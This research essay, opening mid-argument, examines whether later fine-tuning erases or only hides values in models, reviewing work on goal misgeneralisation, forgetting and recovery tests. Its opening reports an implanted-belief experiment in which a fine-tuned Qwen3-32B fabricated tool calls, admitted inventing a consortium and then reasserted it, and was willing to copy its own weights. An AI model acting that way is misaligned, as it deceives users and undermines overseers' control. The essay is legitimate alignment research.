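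If an old value explains the model's behavior, the model should become more protective of AIs that meet the consortium's criteria and treat other AIs as before. One conversation fits this. A user asked whether it was all right to permanently delete an annoying language model, and the fine-tuned model's answer raised no serious objection. When the user added that the language model was a long-horizon agent, the next answer considered whether deletion might resemble ending a person's life. The fine-tuned model's claim to be a person itself fits less well, unless it had inferred that it met the criteria. The choice between giving a resource to a human or to an AI comes closest to a direct test, and the results changed little. However, the judge mostly scored for bad conduct such as deception, and could have missed a small change in who received the resource.

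The training documents make the question harder to settle. The universe context they were based on says that these systems' interests create "genuine claims on those who deploy them" and refers to the protections they are owed. The model may therefore have learned the moral conclusion directly rather than by applying a value it already had. The experiment also included no value training, and the author did not establish beforehand that Qwen3-32B valued moral persons. The experiment therefore can't show whether a particular value survived, although it does show how a new belief can affect behaviour.

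In this experiment, the author added a fact about a report. A model that accepted the report would extend a category, and Qwen3-32B sometimes seemed to accept it, most clearly when it called itself a person. But the model relied on reminders, which suggests that it had mainly stored the report as one more fact. The experiment did not test an improved world model, because the documents covered a single invented finding on a disputed question, and believing that finding would not make a model better at predicting anything else.

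### Other explanations for the results

Four or five runs per scenario are too few to detect a modest change. Some of the original model's runs failed, which often left four runs to compare with the fine-tuned model's five. The author also ran out of time and money before auditing the prompted model. The finding that prompting had more effect therefore comes from the bitcoin questions alone, where the AI is both the wrongdoer and the injured party.

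The experiment had no sham training, meaning control training that matched the refinement in amount and style but lacked the new concept. A copy trained on 6,903 documents about another invented institution might have changed as well. Sutradhar and Roger's finding about invented minerals and rivers makes this a real possibility, at least for the model's tendency to make things up. The author also left out the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in.

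In the welfare interviews, the scoring penalised the implanted belief itself. The fine-tuned model kept explaining the consortium's findings, the auditor objected that no such body existed, and the judge marked the model down for fabrication in every run, although the model was reporting what it had learned. Under pressure, it sometimes admitted making the consortium up and then insisted on it again. Its good result in the four-turn debate had not predicted this. The judge also objected to the model's claims about itself and its willingness to copy its weights, so the belief does not account for the whole increase. The author proposes telling the auditor and the judge about the implanted belief in future.

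The scenario about confidential evidence has a different problem. The fine-tuned model made up calls to its tools, and the judge's concern was mostly about those calls and hardly about AI welfare. The original model also fabricated some information in this scenario, but not about tools. In the other scenarios, the two models differed much less in their tool use, and broken calls did not seem to go with worse scores. The fine-tuning may simply have made the model worse at using tools, but a reader who saw only the scores for the confidential evidence scenario could easily conclude that a belief in AI personhood had made it less trustworthy.

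## Has the model lost a skill rather than a value?

A model that invents tool calls may look untrustworthy when it has only become worse at using its tools. Researchers could similarly misjudge the agent in the underwater vehicle. If later training makes it worse at steering, it will injure more fish while still trying to avoid them. Researchers need evidence that it could have avoided the fish it hit before they conclude that its value has weakened.

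### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Studies of goal misgeneralisation already distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing an ability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal, with capability failure, in which it does nothing sensible in a new environment.

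To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some reward R, or it is a "device", a way of behaving that nothing has optimised. If it is pursuing a reward, the probability of its path is an average over the rewards it might be pursuing:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

Here η_agt(R) is the weight that reward R has before anyone sees the path. A similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent's reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). Langosco and colleagues calculate these probabilities for a simple grid world. In their video-game experiments, they propose a goal that would explain the agent's behaviour.

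One of those games is CoinRun, the platform game in which agents earned points only by fetching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents could still get past enemies and obstacles, but they ran to the right-hand end instead of fetching the coin, because "move right" had worked just as well in training. Agents did much better if even 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

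The experimenters counted it as a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end without the coin. But they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, so those counts show that the agent could finish a level, not that it could fetch a coin from an unusual place.

Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the model still be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting. If it isn't, the failure is one of capability, even if the model's behavior looks purposeful. They call a model capable of a task if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would get it to do the task well quickly compared with learning it from scratch. They call a task a goal if the model already does it well without such help.

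They illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from sphere to sphere and kept losing points. It could see its losses and was able to explore, so it could have done better, but it scored lower than the agent that got stuck.

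### The same task with and without an instruction

Shah's condition suggests a test for value-retention experiments. Researchers run each task once normally, to see what the model does by default, and once with an explicit instruction to pursue the value, to estimate what it can do.

Suppose the agent in the simulated sea accepts typed commands. The researchers prepare 100 situations with cod in the way, so the lesson about whales cannot explain any change. In the normal run, they tell the agent only to make the delivery. In the instructed run, they also tell it to go round every fish, however long that takes. The table gives invented results for the agent before later training and for three possible versions of it afterwards.

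| Agent | Tasks with fish spared, normal run | Tasks with fish spared, instructed run | Spared normally, as a share of doable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Afterwards, with less skill | 70 | 78 | about 90% |
| Afterwards, with a weaker value | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Afterwards, with some of both | 70 | 88 | about 80% |

All three later agents have fallen from 90 to 70, and a researcher who saw only the normal runs would judge them equal. But the agent with less skill can now spare the fish in only 78 tasks even when it is told to. It does so by default in 70 of those, or about 90%, which is the rate it had at the start. Lost skill would be enough to account for its lower score. The agent with a weaker value can still spare the fish every time, and in 30 tasks it doesn't. (The percentages assume that the tasks it passes normally are among those it passes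 when instructed. A task that it passes only without the instruction was probably luck, and the researchers should repeat it.)

An agent can fail the instructed run even though it has the skill. It may have become worse at following instructions in general, or it may disregard this one. To check, the researchers could tell it to go round buoys of the same size and speed as the fish. If it avoids the buoys but still hits the fish, it can still steer and follow instructions. The problem is then specific to fish, such as failing to detect them or being unwilling to spare them. Shah's definition of capability also allows for light fine-tuning, so an agent that fails a task under instruction may still be capable of it. Recovery tests check for this by retraining the agent briefly.

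### Selection bias in the doable tasks

The earlier figure of 90% covers all 100 tasks, while the later one covers only the 78 that the agent can still do. Those 78 are probably the easier ones, with slow fish and short detours. Sparing the fish takes less time in these tasks, so the agent may have spared fish at a higher rate there from the start.

Before later training, the agent injured fish in 10 of the 100 tasks. If all 10 are among the 22 tasks it can no longer do, then it used to spare the fish in all of the other 78 and now does so in 70. Its value has weakened, even though the percentages match. If only 4 of the 10 are among the 22, then it used to spare the fish in 72 of the other 78 and now does so in 70, so lost skill explains nearly all of the fall. The totals in the table are the same in both cases.

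This is selection bias, because later training determines which tasks stay in the comparison, and a task's difficulty can affect both whether the agent can spare the fish and whether it chooses to. Comparing the same 78 tasks at both checkpoints removes much of the bias. Researchers who also train control copies should restrict the comparison to tasks that every copy can do.

Even then, the comparison covers only the 78 tasks in which the agent can spare the fish. In the other 22 it injures fish regardless of its values, and its value may have weakened most where sparing them requires a long detour. The researchers could make easier versions of those tasks, for instance by slowing the fish without shortening the detour. They would also need more than 78 tasks to detect a small change, because with a true rate of 90%, chance alone can easily shift the result by up to 7 percentage points in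 either direction.

### Counting changes task by task

To compare the same tasks, researchers have to keep the result of each one. A fall from 90 to 70 could mean that 20 tasks went from spared to injured, or that 30 did and 10 others improved.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count this way for multiple-choice questions. They define forgetting, F, as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. They also count the share that goes from wrong to right. They argue that averages are misleading because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

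Guessing inflates both counts. A model may guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the k options. Every lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy a has guessed luckily on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. If guesses before and after training are independent, the forgetting that chance alone would produce is

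F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and the corrected figure is F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0). For example, take a test with four options on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and F is 10%. Chance accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.) The correction is rough, since a model that always picks option C when it is unsure breaks both assumptions.

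The formula doesn't carry over directly to steering, because the agent isn't guessing among options. But the agent can still avoid a fish by luck if the fish swims out of its way. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by running a checkpoint from before value training. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent in CoinRun would touch an invisible coin by accident.

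Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected counts to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Item counts matter because a model's total can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. For example, instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and responses, raised the share of questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was estimated to know only from 54.5% to 55.1%. But the model forgot the answers to 10.8% of the questions and gained the answers to 11.4%. It forgot the answers to 25.3% of the questions about culture.

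Results for other kinds of training varied widely. QwQ-32B, which its developers started from a base model and trained to reason, forgot 5.4% and gained 10.3%. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics, forgot 28.8% and gained 4.2%. Larger models usually forgot less, though Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale reasoning training.

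They caution that a wrong answer may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has. Some models trained on code embedded their answers in Python programs, or gave a number instead of the required letter, and the scoring software couldn't always find the answer. Apparent forgetting in the coding models was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples of the format. A value test can go wrong in the same way if a model makes the right choice in a form the scorer doesn't recognise.

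### Default behaviour can drift as well

Knowledge tests mostly measure what a model can do. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) also measures what the model will do by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. The researchers trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical material and compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks.

The table gives some of their results for instruction tuning on legal material, as percentage changes from the original models, averaged over model sizes.

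| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | What the model can do | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Answering underspecified requests | What it will do | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Covering the relevant points | What it will do | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | What it will do | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Following instructions | How it carries out a task | −13.5% | −2.9% |

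Default behaviour drifted more than knowledge in both the Llama and Qwen families. The models gave shorter answers and more often declined requests that lacked necessary details, though Qwen models changed much less than Llama models on most of these measures. But abilities could also fall steeply. Llama's multilingual performance, for example, dropped by 29.4%.

How far scores fell depended heavily on the kind of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Under matched conditions, DPO lowered scores by less than 3% on average, compared with 12.7% for instruction tuning. When DPO followed instruction tuning, it partly reversed the damage, especially to default behaviour.

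Thede and colleagues count all harmful drift as forgetting, but they acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. For example, a shorter answer may be better, and declining a request that lacks necessary information can be sensible. Their measures also don't show how much of a change in default behaviour comes from lost ability, because they mostly test behaviour and ability on different tasks. If a model's mathematics performance fell by 10% and its refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7%, we couldn't subtract one from the other. Running the same task with and without an instruction avoids this problem.

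Llama's 13.5% fall in instruction-following also shows that later training can weaken the ability the instructed run depends on. If that happens, the researchers will underestimate what the agent can do, which is a good reason to include the buoys.

### One tendency behind many values

Even when the instructed run shows that a model still has the skill, a lower score may reflect a simpler change than the loss of the value. Sun, Conmy and Engels found an example in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and fell during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests.

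Each of about 44,000 questions forced a choice between two values from a list of 265. A judge model rated how strongly Olmo's response favoured each value, and the researchers combined the ratings into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. For some values, the response rated most favourable was nearly always a refusal. A model could show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to help copy something. If Olmo refused less often, many values would therefore fall in the ranking at once, even if the answers it did give favoured them as strongly as before.

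Sun and colleagues also wrote a version of the test in which none of the model answers were refusals. Changes on this version still correlated with refusal, though less strongly. So a broader tendency towards caution may have changed too, and removing refusals from a test does not make its values independent of one another.

Other measurements of Olmo fit this pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one benchmark. The figure fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during DPO, and was 3.9% for the final instruction-following model. The released checkpoints differ in both data and training method, so it isn't clear from these figures which of the two was responsible.

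Preference training can change the positions a model expresses as well as how often it refuses, so refusals can't explain every shift during this training. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures the stances models take on a range of topics. When a model already tended to support something and the preference data favoured support, DPO strengthened that tendency. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, largely preserved the stances from supervised fine-tuning.

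Refusing is a propensity, so Olmo did not lose a skill. But a researcher testing whether it still respected intellectual property could easily mistake a general drop in refusals for a change in that value. Similarly, the agent in the simulated sea might become less inclined to take detours of any kind. It would then injure more fish, but it would also pass closer to rocks and buoys, so the researchers should check those distances before concluding that its attitude to fish has changed.

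### Erratic errors and consistent aims

If the agent has come to value only large animals, it should hit small fish consistently, whereas an agent that steers clumsily may hit a fish on one attempt and miss it on the next. Researchers can look for this difference by repeating the same task many times.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this for language models by splitting error into two parts:

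error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to another. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, and one that picks a different option each time has high variance. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is erratic. Earlier researchers measured bias and variance by training several models and comparing them, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and usually sample at least 30 answers to each question.

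Two invented agents show why this helps. Both injure fish in 30% of their attempts across 100 situations. The first injures them every time in the same 30 situations and never in the other 70, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The second has a 30% chance of injuring them in each situation. If sparing counts as 1 and injuring as 0, its average result is 0.7, and the target is 1. Its squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21), or 70%. A single run through the 100 situations would give both agents about the same score.

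Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as erratic as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy.

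A researcher who runs a shutdown scenario once before further training and once after it could mistake ordinary variation between runs for a change in the model's values. If the second test has longer tasks, that alone may make the model's errors more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues treat errors dominated by bias as characteristic of a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal. But a model can make consistent errors without having the wrong goal. An agent that can't detect small fish will hit them every time, whatever it values. Erratic errors don't rule out a change of value either, because an agent that has become nearly indifferent to fish may spare them on some attempts and not others.

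Measuring bias also requires a correct answer to compare with. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the responses varied, since no answer was clearly correct. In the whale experiment, the correct answer depends on whether the value still covers whales.

The instructed run helps to show whether the agent has adopted a new aim or lost the ability to avoid some fish. If it consistently hits small fish but goes round them when told to, it can evidently see them and steer past them. The researchers should then check what else the injured fish have in common, and test new cases that would distinguish a preference for large animals from, say, a reluctance to make long detours.

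## Has later training erased the value or only hidden it?

An agent that goes around fish when told to, but otherwise hits them, still has the skill to avoid them. Later training may have erased the value it was taught, or only hidden it. Researchers call the second case spurious forgetting. A hidden value may return after a little retraining, or even during training on something else, whereas an erased one has to be taught again.

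*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of information that a learner previously had. It distinguishes this from poor performance, since a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate fall in its score, and from a justified change of belief. By this definition, the agent forgets nothing when it learns that whales are mammals, so a test for forgetting should use unaffected cases such as cod. But Sanati and colleagues measure forgetting through the learner's predictions, which don't distinguish an erased fact from one that is stored but inaccessible. To distinguish them, researchers need a recovery test, which uses brief retraining or another small intervention to check whether the earlier learning is still there.

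### Facts that came back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran recovery tests on a language model that they had trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. They invented 200,000 people and gave each of them a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. Training had three stages:

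1. The model read short biographies of 100,000 of these people.
2. It learned to answer questions about people it had already read about, such as when they were born. This stage, called Task 0, taught it no new facts, only how to use the facts it had in answering questions.
3. It learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people it had never read about. This was Task 1.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1, then rose slowly to about 20%. The model had trained on the biographies for 80,000 steps, and Zheng and colleagues doubted that 150 steps could have erased what it learned.

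In the recovery test, checkpoints from throughout training were each retrained for a single pass on half of the Task 0 questions, then tested on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps of Task 1 recovered to nearly 100%, and those from the end of Task 1 still recovered to 96%.

This result is convincing because the model was tested on the other half of the questions. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the held-out facts could not have worked them out from any number of retraining questions. The two accuracy figures come from different measures, but the difference makes the recovery look smaller. The fall was measured by the average probability the model gave to the first token of the correct answer, whereas after retraining the model had to produce the whole answer exactly.

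Zheng and colleagues explain the result by dividing performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They argue that Task 1 quickly undid the model's alignment to Task 0 but left most of the knowledge in place. Their analysis of the weights supports this. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in much the same directions as Task 0 had, while later steps changed them in different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input. Freezing some of those layers during Task 1 raised the final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%, but researchers who study concept refinement can hardly use that method, because repeating old value training would reward or punish the value again.

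The fall occurred with two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) and a wide range of learning rates, so it does not seem to be specific to one training setup. It came later when the model learned more slowly. But when each new task covered only 20 people, the model hardly forgot anything, so a small amount of new training may cause no visible forgetting where a larger amount would.

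In their formal definition, M_A is the model after the old task, M_B is the same model after the new one, and M_A′ is M_B after retraining on data that shares no knowledge with either task. If L is the expected error on the old task, then forgetting is spurious when

L(M_B) ≫ L(M_A) and L(M_A′) = L(M_A)

The equality is stricter than their result, since 96% is slightly below where the model started. Some facts may really have been lost by the end of Task 1.

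### Would ten examples teach refusal afresh?

Zheng and colleagues also report a case closer to a value. They started with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which refused every request in a standard set of harmful instructions. After a short round of further fine-tuning, it refused none of them. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions and trained the altered model on these examples for ten passes. Its refusal rate rose to about 99%.

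The argument that worked for birthdays cannot show that the refusals were stored all along, because ten refusals give the model information about how to treat other harmful requests. A model that can already recognise such requests may need only a few examples to learn the rule "refuse these", even if it never followed that rule before. Testing on new requests shows that the rule generalises, but not whether the ten examples revived it or taught it.

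Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving the same ten examples to a model that never had the value. This control model should otherwise match the original model, including in its later training. A base model with no chat training would be a poor control, because it might fail to refuse only for lack of conversational skill.

In the simulated sea, researchers could train two groups of agents. One group gets value training and then the lesson about mammals, and the other gets only the lesson. Both then get ten practice runs in which they lose points for injuring cod. The table gives invented results for 100 new situations with cod in the way.

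| Possible result | With value training: spared before and after ten runs | Without value training: spared before and after ten runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the value-trained agents improve | 20, then 95 | 20, then 30 | Something from value training was still stored |
| Both groups improve | 20, then 95 | 20, then 95 | Ten runs are enough to teach the value afresh |
| Neither group improves | 20, then 30 | 20, then 30 | The value was erased, or ten runs were too few to revive it |

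If both groups improve, the value may still have been stored, but this test cannot show it. The researchers could repeat it with fewer runs, since two groups that are equal after ten may differ after two. If only the value-trained agents improve, the reason may be that value training also gave them practice at making detours, which could help them learn any rule about avoiding things more quickly. To check, the researchers could include agents that had learned to avoid buoys instead of fish. If these also reach 95, the practice is enough to explain the result.

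Retraining only with cod also lets the researchers check whether the agents start sparing whales again, because whales never appear in the practice runs. If the agents spare only fish, the revived value probably follows the refined concept. If they also spare whales, it probably covers the animals they originally classed as fish, though they may just have learned to avoid anything that swims.

*When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports a recovery test on a model that had learned to carry out multi-step procedures. After training on another task, the model failed all 408 requests that depended on an earlier set of procedures. The experimenters then gave it the identifier of the correct procedure for each request, but not the steps or the details to fill in. Without retraining, the model completed 69.85% of the requests. The control was the original Qwen3-8B, which had never learned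 the procedures. Given the same identifiers, it picked the right procedure for 92.65% of the requests but completed none. The identifiers alone were therefore not enough to do the task, and the trained model must have supplied the rest from what it had learned earlier. About 30% of requests still failed, and for those the procedure may have been lost or may have needed a better cue.

### Why old facts collapse, return and wear away

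A recovery test can show that something survived, but not what was hiding it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, propose an explanation and test it by intervening on trained models. They also used invented biographies. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one used only for the 2,000 people in group A and the other only for the 2,000 in group B. After a small language model had learned all of these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers came only from group B's half.

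Recall of group B's facts barely changed at first. Recall of group A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The experimenters never showed the model a fact about group A again, so the facts it recovered must still have been stored in the model when recall was at 12%. When they instead gave the new people answers from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily.

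Even at the lowest point, the correct answer came first for 86% of group A's facts when Palit and colleagues compared only the answers in group A's half. The model still distinguished these answers from one another, but it had come to rank those in the other half higher.

**The collapse.** To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that behaves in the same way. The network turns each question into a representation, a list of numbers from which it then reads the answer. Questions about the same attribute have similar wording, so their representations have a part in common, and a weight change that corrects one of them moves the others too. At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves, although all of the correct answers lie in one. Every correction therefore includes a push towards that half. These pushes add up and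 move all of the old representations together:

ḣ_a = −α δ̄_B

Here h_a is the representation of an old fact a, and the dot stands for its rate of change during training. α is the overlap between questions, from 0 for questions with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. δ̄_B is the average error on the new facts, expressed as the direction their representations would have to move to increase it. In words, each old representation moves in the direction that reduces the average error on the new facts, at a speed proportional to the overlap.

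On the right-hand side, only the label a depends on which old fact it is. All the old representations therefore shift by the same amount and keep their relative positions, so group A's answers stay in order within their half. If α is 0, the shared shift disappears. The equation is an approximation, but in the simple network it matched the actual movement to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

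Normalisation layers in language models rescale each representation to a fixed length, so if the shared part of a representation grows, the part specific to each fact has to shrink. If the shared part has length s and the specific part has length σ before rescaling, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the total length. This is about 0.71 when the two parts are equally long and 0.32 when the shared part is three times as long.

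Early in fine-tuning, shrinking the individual parts helps the network with the new people, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Later, when the network has learned the individual answers, the shared part drowns them out, and training starts to undo the shift. The shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σγ_sh − sγ_ind

where γ_sh measures how strongly the shared part favours the correct new answers over the network's current guesses, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. At first γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so the expression is positive and the shift grows. Once the guesses have moved to the correct half, γ_sh falls to almost zero, because the shared part cannot help to choose between answers within that half. When γ_ind becomes positive, the shift shrinks and group A's facts become readable again. In a version of the network without normalisation,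 the second term disappears and the old facts never recover.

Part of the forgetting is erosion, which is a real loss. Each new fact also moves the old representations, and it does so differently for each old fact, depending on how similar its question is to the new one. These movements are small, but nothing reverses them, so they build up for as long as the network makes errors on the new facts. In the simple network, when the network finally got an old fact wrong, the wrong answer was twice as likely to belong to the most similar new fact as to one picked at random.

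To test the explanation in the language model, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in each possible answer's score across the old facts about an attribute, then subtracted it. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In a second model closer to standard designs, the same subtraction raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%.

### Recovery is not guaranteed

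The small models were built to show the effect, but Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model its developers had trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts about the real world, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned separate copies on two kinds of new facts. Some copies learned about invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, while others learned which companies make various real products.

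| New facts | Old facts recalled before | After 80 steps | After 400 steps | After 400 steps, with one direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 87% | 28% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 87% | 73% | 55% | 79% |

Recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered in the copies that learned about invented people, but it kept falling in those that learned about products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable the new answers were. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shared shift soon stops being useful. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never removes it.

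The last column shows that many of the missing facts were still stored. For each weight matrix, the experimenters calculated how fine-tuning had changed it and removed the largest component of that change. This brought back many of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. In the model trained for 400 steps on products, the edit also lowered recall of the new facts from 100% to 66%. But it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training, because the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 72% when it first reached 66% on the new ones.

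The products are probably the better guide to concept refinement, because a lesson about mammals teaches the regularity that animals which breathe air and suckle their young belong together, and the model is supposed to use it to classify new cases. If Palit and colleagues are right about the cause, a lesson that works well may be the kind that leaves older learning hidden. This extrapolates from a single pretrained model. Palit and colleagues also acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways, and that recovery through normalisation is likely to be weaker on real data than in their simple network.

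### Why one later test is not enough

In the OLMo copies that learned about invented people, recall of the old facts rose to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, fell to 28% by step 80 and rose again to 38% by step 400. A researcher who tested only once could report an improvement, a severe loss or something in between, depending on when they tested.

Zheng and colleagues saw an even larger swing when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight tasks in sequence. On one task, judging the tone of statements about monetary policy, the model scored 71% straight after learning it, 37% two tasks later, and 0% after the next task, a set of science questions. Its score then rose to 62% after they trained it on arithmetic problems, with no further training on the policy statements. A model that had lost the ability would be unlikely to regain it by learning arithmetic. The score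 of zero may also just mean that the model was answering in the wrong format.

Researchers should therefore measure retention at several checkpoints, many of them near the start of the later training. Palit and colleagues found that retention reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and the number of examples per step. In all of those runs, the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. When the number of new people to learn about was cut from 500 to 125, the lowest point moved from 38% of the new facts learned to 89%. Researchers who compare training runs should line up the checkpoints by progress on the new lesson as well as by step number, and they cannot assume that a threshold from one lesson will apply to another.

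At each checkpoint, researchers should record the ordinary score and the score after a recovery test, which they should run on a copy so that it doesn't restore the value in the original model. If the ordinary score falls but the recovered score stays high, and control models given the same retraining stay low, the value is probably hidden. If the recovered score also falls steadily, the value is probably being erased. Zheng and colleagues' results for the biographies show both to some extent. The ordinary score dropped suddenly to about 10%, while the recovered score declined slowly to 96%. Counting changes item by item also helps distinguish hiding from erasure.

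### An agent that predicts rewards but doesn't pursue them

In some agents, one component can keep information that another no longer uses. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, studied agents with a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how much reward it will bring, and an actor, which chooses what to do. The actor learns mainly by practising inside the world model's predictions, which Nijjer calls dreams. The agents learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, including unlocking a door and crossing a room with obstacles.

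After the fourth task, all three agents (trained from different random seeds) had become bad at the obstacle crossing. They averaged 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.6 was a pass. To find out whether the world model had also forgotten, Nijjer compared the reward it predicted at moments of success in that task with the reward it predicted at moments that earned nothing. The retention ratio is the size of this gap at the end of training divided by its size just after the agent learned the task:

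R = D_final / D_own-phase

A ratio of 1 means the world model distinguishes success as well as it ever did. The ratios for the three agents were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. The world model also predicted rewards nearly as well in the situations the worsened actors reached, so its accuracy was not limited to past good performances.

But the world model kept this knowledge with the help of replay, meaning that the agents stored all of their earlier experience and continued training the world model on it throughout. In agents without replay, later training completely overwrote the representations of the old task. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can have up-to-date knowledge of what earns reward and still fail to act on it, but not that such knowledge survives later training without replay.

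Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on dreams of the obstacle crossing, with no new experience of the task. Reinforcement learning, the actor's usual training method, failed to restore the skill in any of the three agents. One reached 0.84 but fell back to 0.38, and another dropped to zero. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own dreams, as scored by the world model, succeeded in all three, raising their scores from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85.

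A failed recovery test is weak evidence of erasure. If Nijjer had tried only reinforcement learning, the agents would have seemed unable to relearn the task from what they had stored, even though another method could use that information. A successful test can also be misread. Retraining the actor with the world model restored the skill, which shows that the information existed somewhere in the agent, but not that the actor had kept it. The evidence is also limited to one preprint with three small agents per condition, and two of the three were already scoring 0.66 when the retraining began.

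An underwater agent of this design could correctly predict that hitting a cod will lose it points, and hit the cod anyway. A researcher who examined only its reward predictions would conclude that it had kept its value, while one who counted injured fish would conclude the opposite. Reporting both findings is useful because the agent no longer acts on the value but has kept information from which someone could rebuild it.

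### From stored facts to stored values

Most of this evidence concerns facts and skills. The claim that values can also be hidden and recovered is an inference, and there are reasons to think values might behave differently.

A fact such as a birthday has one correct answer that a model cannot guess from other facts, so producing it is good evidence that the model stored it. A value is a general tendency, so there is no single answer to retrieve. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, refusing harmful requests may belong mostly to task alignment, which later training easily undoes. The knowledge that survives might then be only the ability to recognise a harmful request, which a model never taught to refuse could also have. If so, the ten examples would have attached a new tendency to old knowledge, and it would be misleading to say that the value had been there all along. The control without value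 training therefore matters more for values than for facts.

However, the mechanism that Palit and colleagues describe does not obviously depend on the stored items being facts. It needs a normalisation layer, inputs with something in common, and new training that pushes the outputs in one direction. Value training and later lessons could easily meet these conditions. For instance, a later lesson that rewarded fast routes might push the agent towards speed in every situation and so hide its tendency to spare fish.

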